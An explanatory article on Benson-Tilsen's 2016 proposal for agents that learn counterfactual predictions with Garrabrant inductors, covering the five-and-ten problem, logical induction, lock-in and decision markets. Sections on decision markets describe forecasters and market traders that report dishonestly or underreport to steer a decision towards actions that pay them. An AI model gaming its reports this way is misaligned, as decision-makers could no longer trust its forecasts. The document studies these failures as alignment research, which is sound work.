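# Benson-Tilsen's proposal to train Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals

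## Why does an agent need to know what would happen if it did something it will not do?

Decision theory is the study of what makes one choice better than another. A common method in decision theory and artificial intelligence is to list the available actions, predict what each would lead to, and take the one with the best expected result. The second step is one of the harder problems in decision theory, though it looks trivial. In October 2016 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, described a program that learns to make these predictions. His post, about a page long, appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for work in progress that belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California.

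The recipe works when the agent is outside the thing it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a person playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, and the player can imagine trying any input. A program that is part of the world it reasons about has no such function available, because its choice is itself a fact about that world. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers the simplest case, a deterministic program in a deterministic environment. The program will only ever take one action. To compare that action with the others, it has to evaluate worlds in which a fixed computation returns something other than what it does return.

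A statement about such a world is a logical counterfactual, also called a counterpossible. Its premise could not have been true, like "7 is even", whereas the premise of an everyday counterfactual ("if it had rained, the match would have been off") is false but could have been true.

Causal decision theory, the standard academic account, tries to avoid the impossible premise by imagining a change only in the agent's physical movement and holding fixed everything that change does not cause. Soares and Fallenstein object to this method with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. If the other program's chance of cooperating is fixed at p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so causal decision theory recommends defection. But two copies of one program cannot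 make different moves, so the comparison rests partly on outcomes that never happen. Many decision theorists still accept defection here as rational. Soares and Fallenstein do not, and they conclude that the agent should imagine changing the output of its algorithm, wherever that algorithm runs.

Classical logic doesn't help much with this. It counts "if P then Q" as false only when P is true and Q is false, so a false P makes the conditional true whatever Q is. If an agent will output 5, then "if it outputs 10, it gets $10" and "if it outputs 10, it gets nothing" are both true. If it is provable that the agent won't output 10, both conditionals are also provable, by the principle of explosion.

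*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, shows how explosion can make a procedure that searches for proofs choose the wrong action. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and the procedure has to find the best action for a program that always outputs Low. If it tries Med before High, it returns Med, because the program provably never outputs Med, and so "if it outputs Med, the utility is 3" is provable. People reason better than this about impossible premises. They can see that internet cryptography would fail if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem with quickly checkable answers were quick to solve), and this judgement would seem just as sound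 after a proof that P and NP differ.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can misjudge itself, just as the outside procedure in the example above misjudges a very simple program. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its surroundings as two programs, each able to refer to the other's source code. The universe, U, returns 10 if the agent, A, returns 10, and returns 5 if A returns 5. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

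With enough search time, the agent takes the $5, although one would expect its search to find nothing and the agent to take the $10. The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about formal systems that can express claims about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", this is □(□P → P) → □P. Here, P is the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0". The second half of P is the false belief about the $10 bill.

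1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. The agent's search finds it. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true. A does not return 10, so the second half is a conditional with a false premise, and it is true as well. Hence P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use nothing but the source code of the two programs, so the formal system can go through them itself. It thereby proves that if P has a proof, P is true.
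5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The logic is valid, and P is true because the agent acted on it. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. They call the wider problem, which can also arise in agents that don't use proofs, spurious counterfactuals. These are false beliefs about an action's consequences that persist because they stop the agent from ever taking that action. Searching longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

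They admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the program takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. An agent that accepts any proof about both actions, tries short proofs first and takes whichever action comes out better will get the $10, because the non-spurious proof is very short. But this fix is fragile. Replacing U with a program that behaves identically but is hard to analyse makes the non-spurious proof long, while the spurious one hardly grows because it doesn't depend on U's inner workings.

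Benson-Tilsen had already worked on a related case in a 2014 technical report for MIRI, in which the agent is a procedure that goes through outcomes from best to worst. Soares and Fallenstein summarise his argument. Suppose the system could prove that the agent never takes action a. By explosion, it could also prove that a leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent would then either return a, which is a contradiction, or return another action with a proof of that same outcome. So the agent gets the best outcome that any proof can secure. If a false belief made an untaken action look very good, this agent would take the action and disprove the belief. The five-and-ten agent falsely believes that an action would turn out badly, so it never takes the action and never tests the belief. Benson-Tilsen's result is still narrow, because the procedure needs an oracle to tell it which proofs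 exist and can't handle outcomes that depend on chance.

People do not get stuck like this. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may have an absurd idea of what taking the $5 would involve ("I'd have to be blind!"), but she still takes the $10. The example interests Demski and Garrabrant because it is so simple. Everything is known and the agent only has to choose the larger sum, yet they could not say formally what a sound decision-maker does. They are not worried that intelligent machines will fail because they work out their own actions in advance.

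### Probabilities for mathematical facts

An agent that is unsure what it will do can use probability to consider several actions without contradiction, but the results can mislead it about what those actions would cause. The probability of outcome B given action A is usually defined as P(B and A) divided by P(A), which is 0/0 if the agent is certain that it will not take A. A little doubt makes the fraction well defined, but not necessarily useful for choosing an action. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it is probably broken, and bad things follow, so it goes left. The conditional probability may be quite accurate as evidence about the agent, but it carries no information about what lies along the right-hand path.

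A more basic obstacle is also that ordinary probability theory leaves no room for doubt about the output of a known program, and an agent's own decision is such an output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require whatever follows from a statement to be at least as probable as the statement itself, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having computed anything. Someone who has not done the calculation would more reasonably say 10%. Doubt of this kind, which more thinking could remove without any observation of the outside world, is called logical uncertainty.

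Garrabrant and colleagues use an imaginary stock market to assign probabilities to sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, the market gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1, which serves as a reasoner's probability that the sentence is true. A deductive process runs alongside the market. It is a slow program that adds proved sentences to a list day by day. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.

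A trader is a program that tries to make money from bad prices. Each day it outputs a trading strategy, a rule for how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell given the prices so far. The rule must be continuous, so that small changes in price produce small changes in the order. Otherwise some sentences would have no stable price. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader might buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 or above, and no price would stop it from trading. Continuity guarantees a price in between at which the trader does nothing.

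A market is a logical inductor if no trader computable in time polynomial in the day number, n, exploits it. On day n, a trader's holdings have a possible value for each assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent, by propositional logic, with what the deductive process has proved by then. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. For example, suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the sentence is proved, the shares might be worth nothing, so the trader's possible loss grows by 50 cents a day. After the proof, every share is worth a dollar and each new purchase gains 50 cents. The trader's total gain then grows without limit while its possible loss stays bounded, so this market is not a logical inductor.

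Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such markets exist by giving an algorithm, called LIA, that produces one, and they derive many good properties from the one criterion. For example, if no efficient method predicts the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" tends to 10% as n grows. The algorithm is unusable in practice because it is very slow and the guarantees hold only in the long run.

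The logical induction criterion does not guarantee sound beliefs about impossibilities. "Logical Induction" opens with a list of desiderata for reasoning under logical uncertainty, and the 16th is that a good reasoner should give reasonable answers to questions about contradictory states of affairs. In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false would have mentioned non-modular elliptic curves. A year later the theorem had been proved, so by the rules of logic its falsehood now implies that 1 = 2. The earlier answer still seems better, and there is some reason to hope that a logical inductor would give it. Until the inductor finds a proof, it has to assign some probability to the theorem being false, and if the proof takes a long time to find, its prices in the meantime are probably reasonable. But Garrabrant and colleagues could find no guarantee of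 this. In the limit, the price of "Fermat's last theorem is false" goes to 0, and so does the price of that sentence in conjunction with any other. A conditional probability is the ratio of these two prices, which can behave arbitrarily as both approach 0.

The definition of exploitation also leaves the inductor's beliefs about untaken actions unconstrained. The paper's theorem on conditioning is that a logical inductor conditioned on a sentence is still a logical inductor, over the deductive process with that sentence added. If the sentence is refutable, eventually no consistent assignment remains. From then on, there is no assignment under which to value a trader's holdings, so no trader can accumulate unlimited gains and any prices meet the criterion. This happens routinely with a deterministic agent, because once the deductive process has proved which action the agent took, it has refuted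 the sentences describing every other action.

Benson-Tilsen's post uses a variant called the universal Garrabrant inductor, or UGI ("Garrabrant inductor" was the name for a logical inductor in 2016). A UGI is a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of bits. Each bit stands for a basic sentence, 1 for true and 0 for false, and the resulting probabilities of compound sentences must form a logical inductor over an empty deductive process, one that never outputs a theorem. A UGI differs in two ways from the inductor that LIA builds. First, a UGI has a full probability distribution every day, which makes conditional probabilities easier to handle before the limit, whereas LIA's prices cover finitely many sentences on any given day and become a consistent distribution only in the limit. Second, LIA takes theorems from its deductive process, whereas a UGI is conditioned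 on them, so a single UGI can serve for Peano arithmetic under one set of conditions and for set theory under another.

### The post and its setting

*Logical Induction*, of which Benson-Tilsen was the second author, was the main news in MIRI's newsletter for October 2016, which also listed universal inductors among the new topics on the forum. His post on counterfactuals is dated 27 October 2016 in the archive of GreaterWrong (2016), an alternative front end for the discussion site LessWrong. He credited the ideas to "Scott [Garrabrant], me, and possibly others", and thanked Nisan Stiennon for working through the details of an earlier version. He was not yet a full-time MIRI researcher. According to a biography from the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, he joined in June 2017, on leave from a doctoral programme in logic at Berkeley. In his *Index of some decision theory posts*,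 which MIRI's newsletter for November 2016 mentioned, he summed up the proposal as learning from the consequences of actions taken by similar, "logically previous" agents.

MIRI took up such questions because it was concerned about machines more capable than people. Soares and Fallenstein argued that a poor decision by such a machine at a critical moment could be catastrophic, and that good test results give little assurance about how it would act in situations nobody foresaw. They gave the example of an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design an oscillating circuit but instead turned the tracks on its motherboard into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. They thought it would be hard to justify much confidence in any practical shortcut to good decisions without a formal account of what a good decision is. They also doubted that a machine could be left to repair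 its own decision theory, because by their analysis an agent that starts out with causal decision theory would correct its behaviour only for problems that begin after the correction.

Benson-Tilsen's *Desiderata for decision theory*, a much longer companion piece posted shortly before the one on counterfactuals, lists what a theory of decision-making should achieve. He wanted decision theory to direct a reasoning process towards working out how to achieve particular goals, and to direct autonomous agents to achieve such goals reliably. But he wrote that building capable and well-aligned AI might not require a deeper theory. On one reading of the approach of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, appeals to suitably amplified human judgement could settle the philosophical problems well enough. Benson-Tilsen still thought the theory well worth pursuing, because it was an identifiable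 and fundamental part of AI design and might take a long time to develop, however many people worked on it.

One item on Benson-Tilsen's list is that an agent's picture of "the world in which I take this action given this input" should be as correct as possible. He called this requirement very abstract, and said it was hard to formalise and hard to tell when it had been achieved. He also thought it potentially very important, since several other items on the list might reduce to it.

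## How does the proposed agent learn and choose?

Benson-Tilsen's agent uses a market to predict what the world would be like if it took each available action. The market is a logical inductor with a separate set of prices for each action. The agent reads those prices as probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Most of the design comes from LIA, the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues devised, which has three subroutines called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

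### How LIA sets its prices

MarketMaker chooses one day's prices so that a given trader can hardly profit from them. Its input includes the trader's strategy for the day, so it can compute what the trader would do at any prices. One can adjust any trial prices by raising each sentence's price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowering it by the number it would sell, and cutting the results off at 0 and 1. Strategies are continuous, so this adjustment is too, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only sentences that already cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world, meaning any assignment of true and false to the sentences.

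For example, suppose a trader buys 0.7 − p shares of a sentence whose price is p. The adjustment changes the price to p + (0.7 − p) = 0.7, at which the trader buys nothing. If a trader instead buys one share regardless of the price, the adjustment raises the price to $1, at which the purchase can't make money.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so on day n MarketMaker searches through rational prices until it finds a set at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Each order involves finitely many sentences, so there are finitely many cases to check. Over all days, the trader's gains can't exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1, so the trader doesn't exploit the market.

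Budgeter caps a trader's losses at a budget of $b. For every world that the deductive process hasn't yet ruled out, it adds up what the trader's past trades are worth there. If that total has ever fallen to −b, Budgeter cancels all the trader's further orders. Otherwise it shrinks today's order just enough that the total can't fall below −b in any remaining world. Suppose a trader with a $5 budget has lost $3 in some world, and today's order could lose another $4 there. The trader has $2 left in that world, so Budgeter cuts the order in half, or by more if another world requires it.

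TradingFirm merges all efficient traders into one. It lists them by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and it treats a program that doesn't return a valid strategy in time as placing no orders. The kth trader on the list starts trading on day k. TradingFirm runs a copy of each trader under every whole-dollar budget, gives the copy of trader k with budget $b a weight of 2^−(k+b), and adds up the weighted orders. The sum has infinitely many terms, but TradingFirm can compute it because by day n only n traders are active, none can have lost more than some computable amount, and all budgets above that amount give the same order.

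The market learns through these budgets. Half of a trader's weight belongs to its $1 copy, a quarter to its $2 copy, and so on. Once the trader's losses reach $1, the $1 copy stops trading and the trader's influence on prices halves. When losses reach $2, it halves again. A trader with winnings can place larger orders before it reaches a cap.

On each day, LIA passes the price history to TradingFirm and the resulting strategy to MarketMaker:

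LIAₙ = MarketMakerₙ(TradingFirmₙ(LIA₁, …, LIAₙ₋₁), LIA₁, …, LIAₙ₋₁)

No efficient trader can exploit these prices. If one did, one of its budgeted copies would exploit them too. TradingFirm's combined order includes a fixed fraction of that copy's trades, and the other copies together can lose at most $2, because the weighted budgets add up to $2. TradingFirm's gains would then be unlimited, but MarketMaker keeps them to at most $1.

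### A market for each action

In LIA, a trader's strategy depends only on the day. Benson-Tilsen gives traders a second input, an action that the agent might take that day, so a trader can return one strategy for "left" and a different one for "right". MarketMaker runs once for each action, and the belief state Pₙ[a] it produces represents the market's predictions about the world in which the agent takes action a. Only Pₙ[aₙ], the belief state for the action the agent actually takes, enters the price history, and only trades at those prices count towards a trader's gains and losses.

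The traders receive the action as an input, whereas an ordinary conditional probability would treat it as one more sentence with a price. Pₙ[a] can therefore be defined without dividing by the probability of a, even if the agent is certain not to take a. In *Open problem*, a later post on beliefs about logical facts, Benson-Tilsen considers systems that assign a distribution to each set of supposed results of computations. He points out that such systems are strictly more general than a single distribution conditioned on those results. For example, causal counterfactuals need not obey the ratio rule for conditional probabilities.

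The proposal actually describes a sequence of agents, A₁, A₂ and so on, one for each day. Each makes one choice, and each has its own utility function, Uₙ. The "days" need not be days in the world. They index how much computation an agent does, and Aₙ finds out what the earlier agents did by running them. The function that produces its beliefs is as follows, with a prime to mark the modified TradingFirm:

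```
Counterfactuals(n):
    for i = 1, …, n−1:
        hist[i] ← Counterfactuals(i)[A_i]
    for each action a:
        P[a] ← MarketMaker(TradingFirm′(a, A_1 … A_(n−1), hist), hist)
    return P
```

The first loop rebuilds the history. For each earlier day it recomputes the belief states for all the actions, works out which action that day's agent chose, and keeps the belief state for that action alone. The second loop sets today's prices, once per action, against the same history. With Pₙ as the output of Counterfactuals(n), the agent's choice is

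Aₙ = argmax over a of Σ Pₙ[a](σ) · Uₙ(σ), where σ ranges over 2ⁿ, the set of bit strings of length n.

Here Pₙ[a](σ) is the probability that the infinite string of truth values begins with σ, and Uₙ(σ) is how much the agent values a world that begins that way. Uₙ doesn't take the action as an input, so one action can look better than another only because the traders predict different bits for each action. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, a later forum post that borrows Benson-Tilsen's notation, gives the simplest possible utility function, the value of a single bit.

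TradingFirm′ needs the list of past actions because it calls Budgeter, which reconstructs a trader's earlier orders to calculate how much the trader can still lose. Each of those orders depended on an action. If a trader bought a sentence under "left" and sold it under "right", its holdings depend on which action the agent took. The agent hasn't chosen today's action yet, so Budgeter caps the trader's losses separately for each candidate action. A trader with $2 remaining can risk $2 in the market for "left" and another $2 in the market for "right", since only one of the two trades will count.

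The recursion is not circular, because today's prices depend only on earlier agents' actions. But the program repeats work unless it stores its results. Without storage, Counterfactuals(n) makes 2ⁿ⁻¹ calls in total, counting itself, even if one call per earlier day supplies both the action and the belief state. That is 4 calls on day 3 and more than 500 million on day 30. With storage, n calls are enough.

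### Three days with two actions

Suppose that the agent can go left or right, and that Uₙ is simply the nth bit, so each agent wants its own bit to be 1. On day n, the traders bet only on that bit, whose price is p. Trader 1 buys 0.8 − p shares if the action is "left" and 0.3 − p if it is "right", where a negative number means a sale. Trader 2 is keener on going right, and buys 0.2 − p and 0.9 − p. Trader 3 buys 0.1 − p and 0.9 − p. While no budget binds, their total weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. If MarketMaker finds the exact fixed point each time, it arrives at a weighted average of the active traders' opinions:

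| Day | Active traders | Price if left | Price if right | Action | Enters the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Left | P₁[left] |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Left | P₂[left] |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | Right | P₃[right] |

The algorithm has computed six markets, and three of them enter the history. On day 1, trader 1 is alone and the price matches its opinion, so it trades nothing. On day 2, trader 1 buys 0.2 shares in the market for "left" at 60 cents, while trader 2 sells 0.4. If the second bit is 1, trader 1 gains 8 cents and trader 2 loses 16. In the market for "right", the two traders take opposite positions at 50 cents, but the agent didn't go right, so neither gains or loses anything from those trades.

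On day 3, trader 3's arrival leads the agent to choose "right", and the traders' opinions about going right count for the first time. Three days are too few for any budget to run out. If trader 2 kept losing 16 cents a day, its $1 copy would run out of money on the seventh losing day, and from then on trader 2's opinions about both actions would carry half as much weight.

### The claim about the actions taken

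Benson-Tilsen's one formal claim about this algorithm is that the sequence P₁[a₁], P₂[a₂], …, the belief states for the actions the agents take, is a UGI over the class of efficient traders with access to those actions. He doesn't spell out a proof, but LIA's proof should carry over with few changes.

For each candidate action, MarketMaker sets prices at which TradingFirm′'s order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ in any world. It does this before the agent chooses, so the bound holds for whichever action the agent takes. This timing matters because a tiny change in prices can flip the agent's choice, and MarketMaker can handle only continuous strategies. While it sets prices for each action, that action is fixed, so the strategy is continuous. TradingFirm′ therefore gains at most $1 in total along the sequence of actions taken. No efficient trader can exploit this sequence, even with the help of the actual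 actions, because one of its budgeted copies inside TradingFirm′ would then exploit it too, and TradingFirm′'s gains would be unlimited, as in LIA.

Access to the actions gives the traders an advantage, because the agent's algorithm is far too slow for an efficient trader to predict today's action by running it. The claim therefore covers traders that could not otherwise make the same trades. It also covers every ordinary efficient trader, since a trader can ignore the action it receives.

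The argument does not cover the sequence of belief states for any other action. If the agent goes left, MarketMaker has still limited what TradingFirm′ could gain that day in the market for "right", but no trader loses budget for a bad prediction there.

Even for the actions taken, the guarantee is weak on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so every price on day 23 could be set to 0. A reasoner that keeps thinking can recover from one bad day, but in Benson-Tilsen's scheme A₂₃ would make its only choice with those prices. There is also no general way to work out how many days are enough for prices to become accurate. For a logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations, Garrabrant and colleagues show that no computable function gives, for every theorem, a day after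 which its price stays within a chosen distance of $1.

### Gaps in the specification

In his index of decision theory posts, Benson-Tilsen describes the proposal as a way to predict both "action- and policy-counterfactuals", where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. The post covers only agents that take a single action without observing anything first. An obvious extension would give each trader a candidate policy instead of an action. The number of markets would then grow quickly, because two actions and ten possible observations already give 1,024 policies. Benson-Tilsen doesn't say whether a trader's score should depend on the whole policy or only on the action it leads to.

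Some smaller details are also missing. LIA's MarketMaker doesn't return the full distribution over bit strings that the choice rule requires, but a similar fixed-point argument works for distributions, so this gap is easy to fill. It is less clear whether traders have access to the agent's earlier actions. As described, a trader receives the day and one candidate action, but to sell whatever it bought on the days when the agent went left, it would also need a record of which days those were.

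The most serious omission concerns how trades pay off. In the three-day example, trader 1 gained 8 cents "if the second bit is 1". In LIA, the deductive process establishes that it is. Once it proves that the bit is 1, the worlds in which the bit is 0 drop out of Budgeter's calculation, and trader 1 no longer has to hold money to cover a loss. A UGI has an empty deductive process, so no world ever drops out. Unless the two traders reverse their trades, both carry a possible loss on that bet forever.

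In an ordinary UGI, traders can get round this by making their bets conditional. Let T be the conjunction of the theorems some theory has proved so far. A trader that expects a sentence φ to be true can buy shares in "T and φ" and sell enough shares in T to cover the cost. If T is false, the bet is void and the trader neither gains nor loses. Suppose φ is later proved and added to T. Worlds in which φ is false still count, but all the trader's new bets are void there, so its losses in those worlds stop growing and don't limit what it can stake elsewhere. This is roughly why a UGI conditioned on the axioms of Peano arithmetic works as a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic.

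Benson-Tilsen uses the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π to illustrate how such a market learns. On day 10, a UGI conditioned on enough axioms to define the digit can do little better than assign a 50% probability to it being 1. By day 10¹⁰⁰, that probability is close to 0 or 1 because traders have had time to compute the digit, even though nobody has given the market the answer.

The proposal's choice rule, however, uses Pₙ[a](σ) without conditioning. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes universal induction as a model of uncertainty about which theory one is in. An expected utility calculated from the unconditioned distribution would average over all those theories, including ones in which the bits meant to describe the agent's payoff have nothing to do with its source code. One repair is to condition each Pₙ[a] on the theorems proved so far before calculating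 expected utility. Another is to give Budgeter a deductive process that outputs theorems, as in LIA, but the belief states for the actions taken would then form a logical inductor over that theory instead of a UGI. Benson-Tilsen does not choose between these repairs.

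## Can the agent learn about actions it never takes?

Benson-Tilsen ended his post by saying that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals". This problem arises because traders are scored only on the action taken, so a prediction about any other action doesn't affect a trader's score, whether it is absurd or correct.

In his list of desiderata, Benson-Tilsen gives the example of an agent that thinks, "if I take the $10 bill, then bees". The agent therefore never takes the bill and never learns that there would have been no bees. Agents that search for proofs can get stuck this way through Löb's theorem, as in the five-and-ten problem. Agents that learn from experience can get stuck more simply, by starting with a false belief strong enough to keep them from taking the action. Benson-Tilsen calls this "lock-in".

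The market cannot weed out such beliefs. For any trader that makes sensible predictions about both "left" and "right", TradingFirm′'s list includes another that makes the same bets about "left" but predicts bees on the right. As long as the agent goes left, the two traders earn the same amount. Their relative influence on the prices for "right" therefore depends on their starting weights, which depend on the order in which TradingFirm′ happens to list programs.

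### A market with two traders

This example uses a market much simpler than LIA. Each day, an agent chooses between a safe action, which always pays 0.5, and a risky action, which pays 1 if that day's bit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Two traders agree about the safe action, but for the risky one, an optimist forecasts a 0.9 chance of success and a pessimist forecasts 0.1. The price of the risky action is the average of the two forecasts, weighted by the traders' wealth, which totals 1. After each result, the market multiplies each trader's wealth by the probability they gave that result, then rescales the total to 1. This is Bayes' rule, with wealth in place of prior probability.

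| Wealth (optimist, pessimist) | Price of risky action | Action | Result | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.34 | Safe | Pays 0.5 | 0.34 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.66 | Risky | Bit is 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.34 | Risky (forced) | Bit is 1 | 0.74 |

In the first row, the price is below 0.5, so the agent plays safe. Both traders predicted the safe payoff equally well, so their wealth doesn't change, and the same thing happens every day after that, even if the bit would have been 1 every time.

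In the second row, the optimist is richer, so the agent tries the risky action, which fails. Before rescaling, the optimist's wealth drops from 0.7 to 0.07 and the pessimist's from 0.3 to 0.27. The price falls to about 0.26 and the agent goes back to the safe action. The market can correct false optimism this way after one trial, but false pessimism persists without forcing because the agent never tries the risky action. In the third row, something forces the agent to try the risky action once, and it succeeds. That one success lifts the price from 0.34 to about 0.74, and from then on the agent takes the risky action without being forced.

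Bad luck can also create a false fear. Suppose the bit is 1 on 90% of days and the optimist starts with 0.7 of the wealth. Each success multiplies the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the pessimist's by 9, and each failure divides it by 9. The agent gives up for good as soon as failures outnumber successes, which happens with probability 1/9. It then earns 0.5 a day instead of an average of 0.9.

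The same lock-in is possible in Benson-Tilsen's algorithm. Suppose TradingFirm′ includes an extra trader that has a large but finite budget, bets only in the market for the $10 bill, and always bets on a bad result. The proof of Benson-Tilsen's guarantee still works, because it requires only that the traders' combined possible losses are limited. If the extra trader's budget is much larger than all the others' combined, it can hold the predicted value of taking the $10 close to zero. The agent then takes the $5 every day, and the extra trader never loses money.

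This worst case doesn't show how often lock-in would happen. New traders join every day, and a newcomer can change the agent's choice, as trader 3 did in the three-day example. The agent then tries the other action by accident. But each newcomer starts with half the weight of the one before, so nothing ensures that such accidents keep happening.

### Paying for forecasts about every action

Researchers on decision markets have studied whether a different payment rule could reward good forecasts about untaken actions. In a decision market, an idea of the economist Robin Hanson, experts forecast the results of each available action, and a decision-maker reads the forecasts before choosing an action. The market voids all bets on the other actions, as Benson-Tilsen's scheme does.

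*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market currently gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the chances are 70% and 80%. If she reports this honestly, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because she hasn't improved the forecast for B. If she instead pushes the forecast for B below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert is rewarded for improving the forecast for A.

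Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule can make honesty the expert's uniquely best choice if and only if every action has some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts. The condition is necessary because, if some action has no chance of being taken, two experts who disagree only about that action both expect the same payment from any given report. Their honest reports differ, so honesty can't be the uniquely best choice for both of them.

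When every action has some chance of being taken, the decision-maker can divide each score by the probability of the action taken. A forecast about an action with a 1% chance is then scored only if that action is taken, but its score is multiplied by 100. On average, an expert earns as much as if the market had scored her forecasts for every action, so she gains nothing by steering the decision. However, the largest possible payout grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. Chen and colleagues also doubt that a real manager would keep a promise to sometimes hire the slower developer.

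These experts choose their forecasts to maximise their payments, whereas the traders in Benson-Tilsen's scheme are all the efficient programs, but the obstacle is the same. If the agent has no chance of taking an action, the market will never observe anything that depends on the truth about that action, so the truth can't affect anyone's payment. Some of the programs will also behave like the dishonest expert. A trader that is unusually good at predicting the results of "left" can bet against "right" for free, and so help to keep the agent choosing "left", where the trader makes its money.

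*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) discusses a related conflict between honest reports and the decisions that depend on them. It reports that Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that when reports determine the decision, only the expected utility of the recommended action can be elicited truthfully. That result is even closer to Benson-Tilsen's guarantee, which also covers only the belief state for the action taken.

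Simulations show a similar dependence on the starting point. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) trained a single forecaster in a market whose decision-maker always took the action with the best forecast. Depending on its initial parameters, the forecaster learned either to report accurately or to underreport selectively.

A later result avoids random choices but doesn't provide the missing information about untaken actions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) scores each of several competing forecasters by its accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. Steering the decision towards a more predictable action no longer raises a forecaster's score, because it makes the rivals' forecasts more accurate too. The decision-maker can then take the best action every time. But the main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities,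 and forecasts for untaken actions still go unscored. In lock-in, the traders don't know the truth about the untaken action, and the market has to identify which of them is right.

### What exploration costs

An agent could avoid lock-in by exploring, which means occasionally taking an action that looks worse in order to test its beliefs about that action. Benson-Tilsen notes that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, generally avoids lock-in this way. But he also says that an agent should not take potentially catastrophic actions purely to gather information, and that the two requirements seem to be in direct conflict.

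One possible answer is to let the agent explore only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by exploring. In the two-trader market, this works well if the fear is mild. With the price at 0.34, a trial loses 0.16 on average compared with playing safe. At the market's price, the trial has a 34% chance of raising the price to 0.74, after which the agent would expect to earn 0.24 more per day. The expected gain is therefore about 0.08 for each later day, so the total gain exceeds the loss if more than two days remain.

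Trials are harder to justify when the fear is strong. If the optimist has only 0.01 of the wealth, the price is about 0.11, and only three successes in a row would lift it above 0.5. The market gives such a run a probability below 1%, so the trials would be worthwhile only if roughly 170 more days followed them. If the pessimist predicted a disaster instead of a lost payoff, no realistic number of days might be enough. All these figures come from the beliefs that the trials are supposed to test. Benson-Tilsen himself objects that the agent may estimate the value of information with bad reasoning that only exploration could correct, and that the same reasoning may prevent it from noticing the problem.

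Benson-Tilsen's own agents would have even less reason to explore, since each makes only one choice. An agent that gives up utility to test an action gains nothing from the result, unless its utility function also rewards the success of later agents.

Some failures also leave no record to learn from. Benson-Tilsen imagines an agent whose action crashes the operating system and interrupts training. The training process never penalises that action, so the worst outcomes are missing from the agent's data.

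Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove how dangerous exploration can be for reinforcement learners that are certain to end up acting as well as possible from wherever they find themselves, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that some neglected course of action has become the best one. If it keeps having opportunities to destroy itself, with at least some fixed chance of success, it will eventually do so.

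Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible to the agent. When the event is the agent's destruction, they describe the second possibility as incapacitation, because an advanced agent that could no longer destroy itself would have lost much of its ability to act. The proof assumes that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever.

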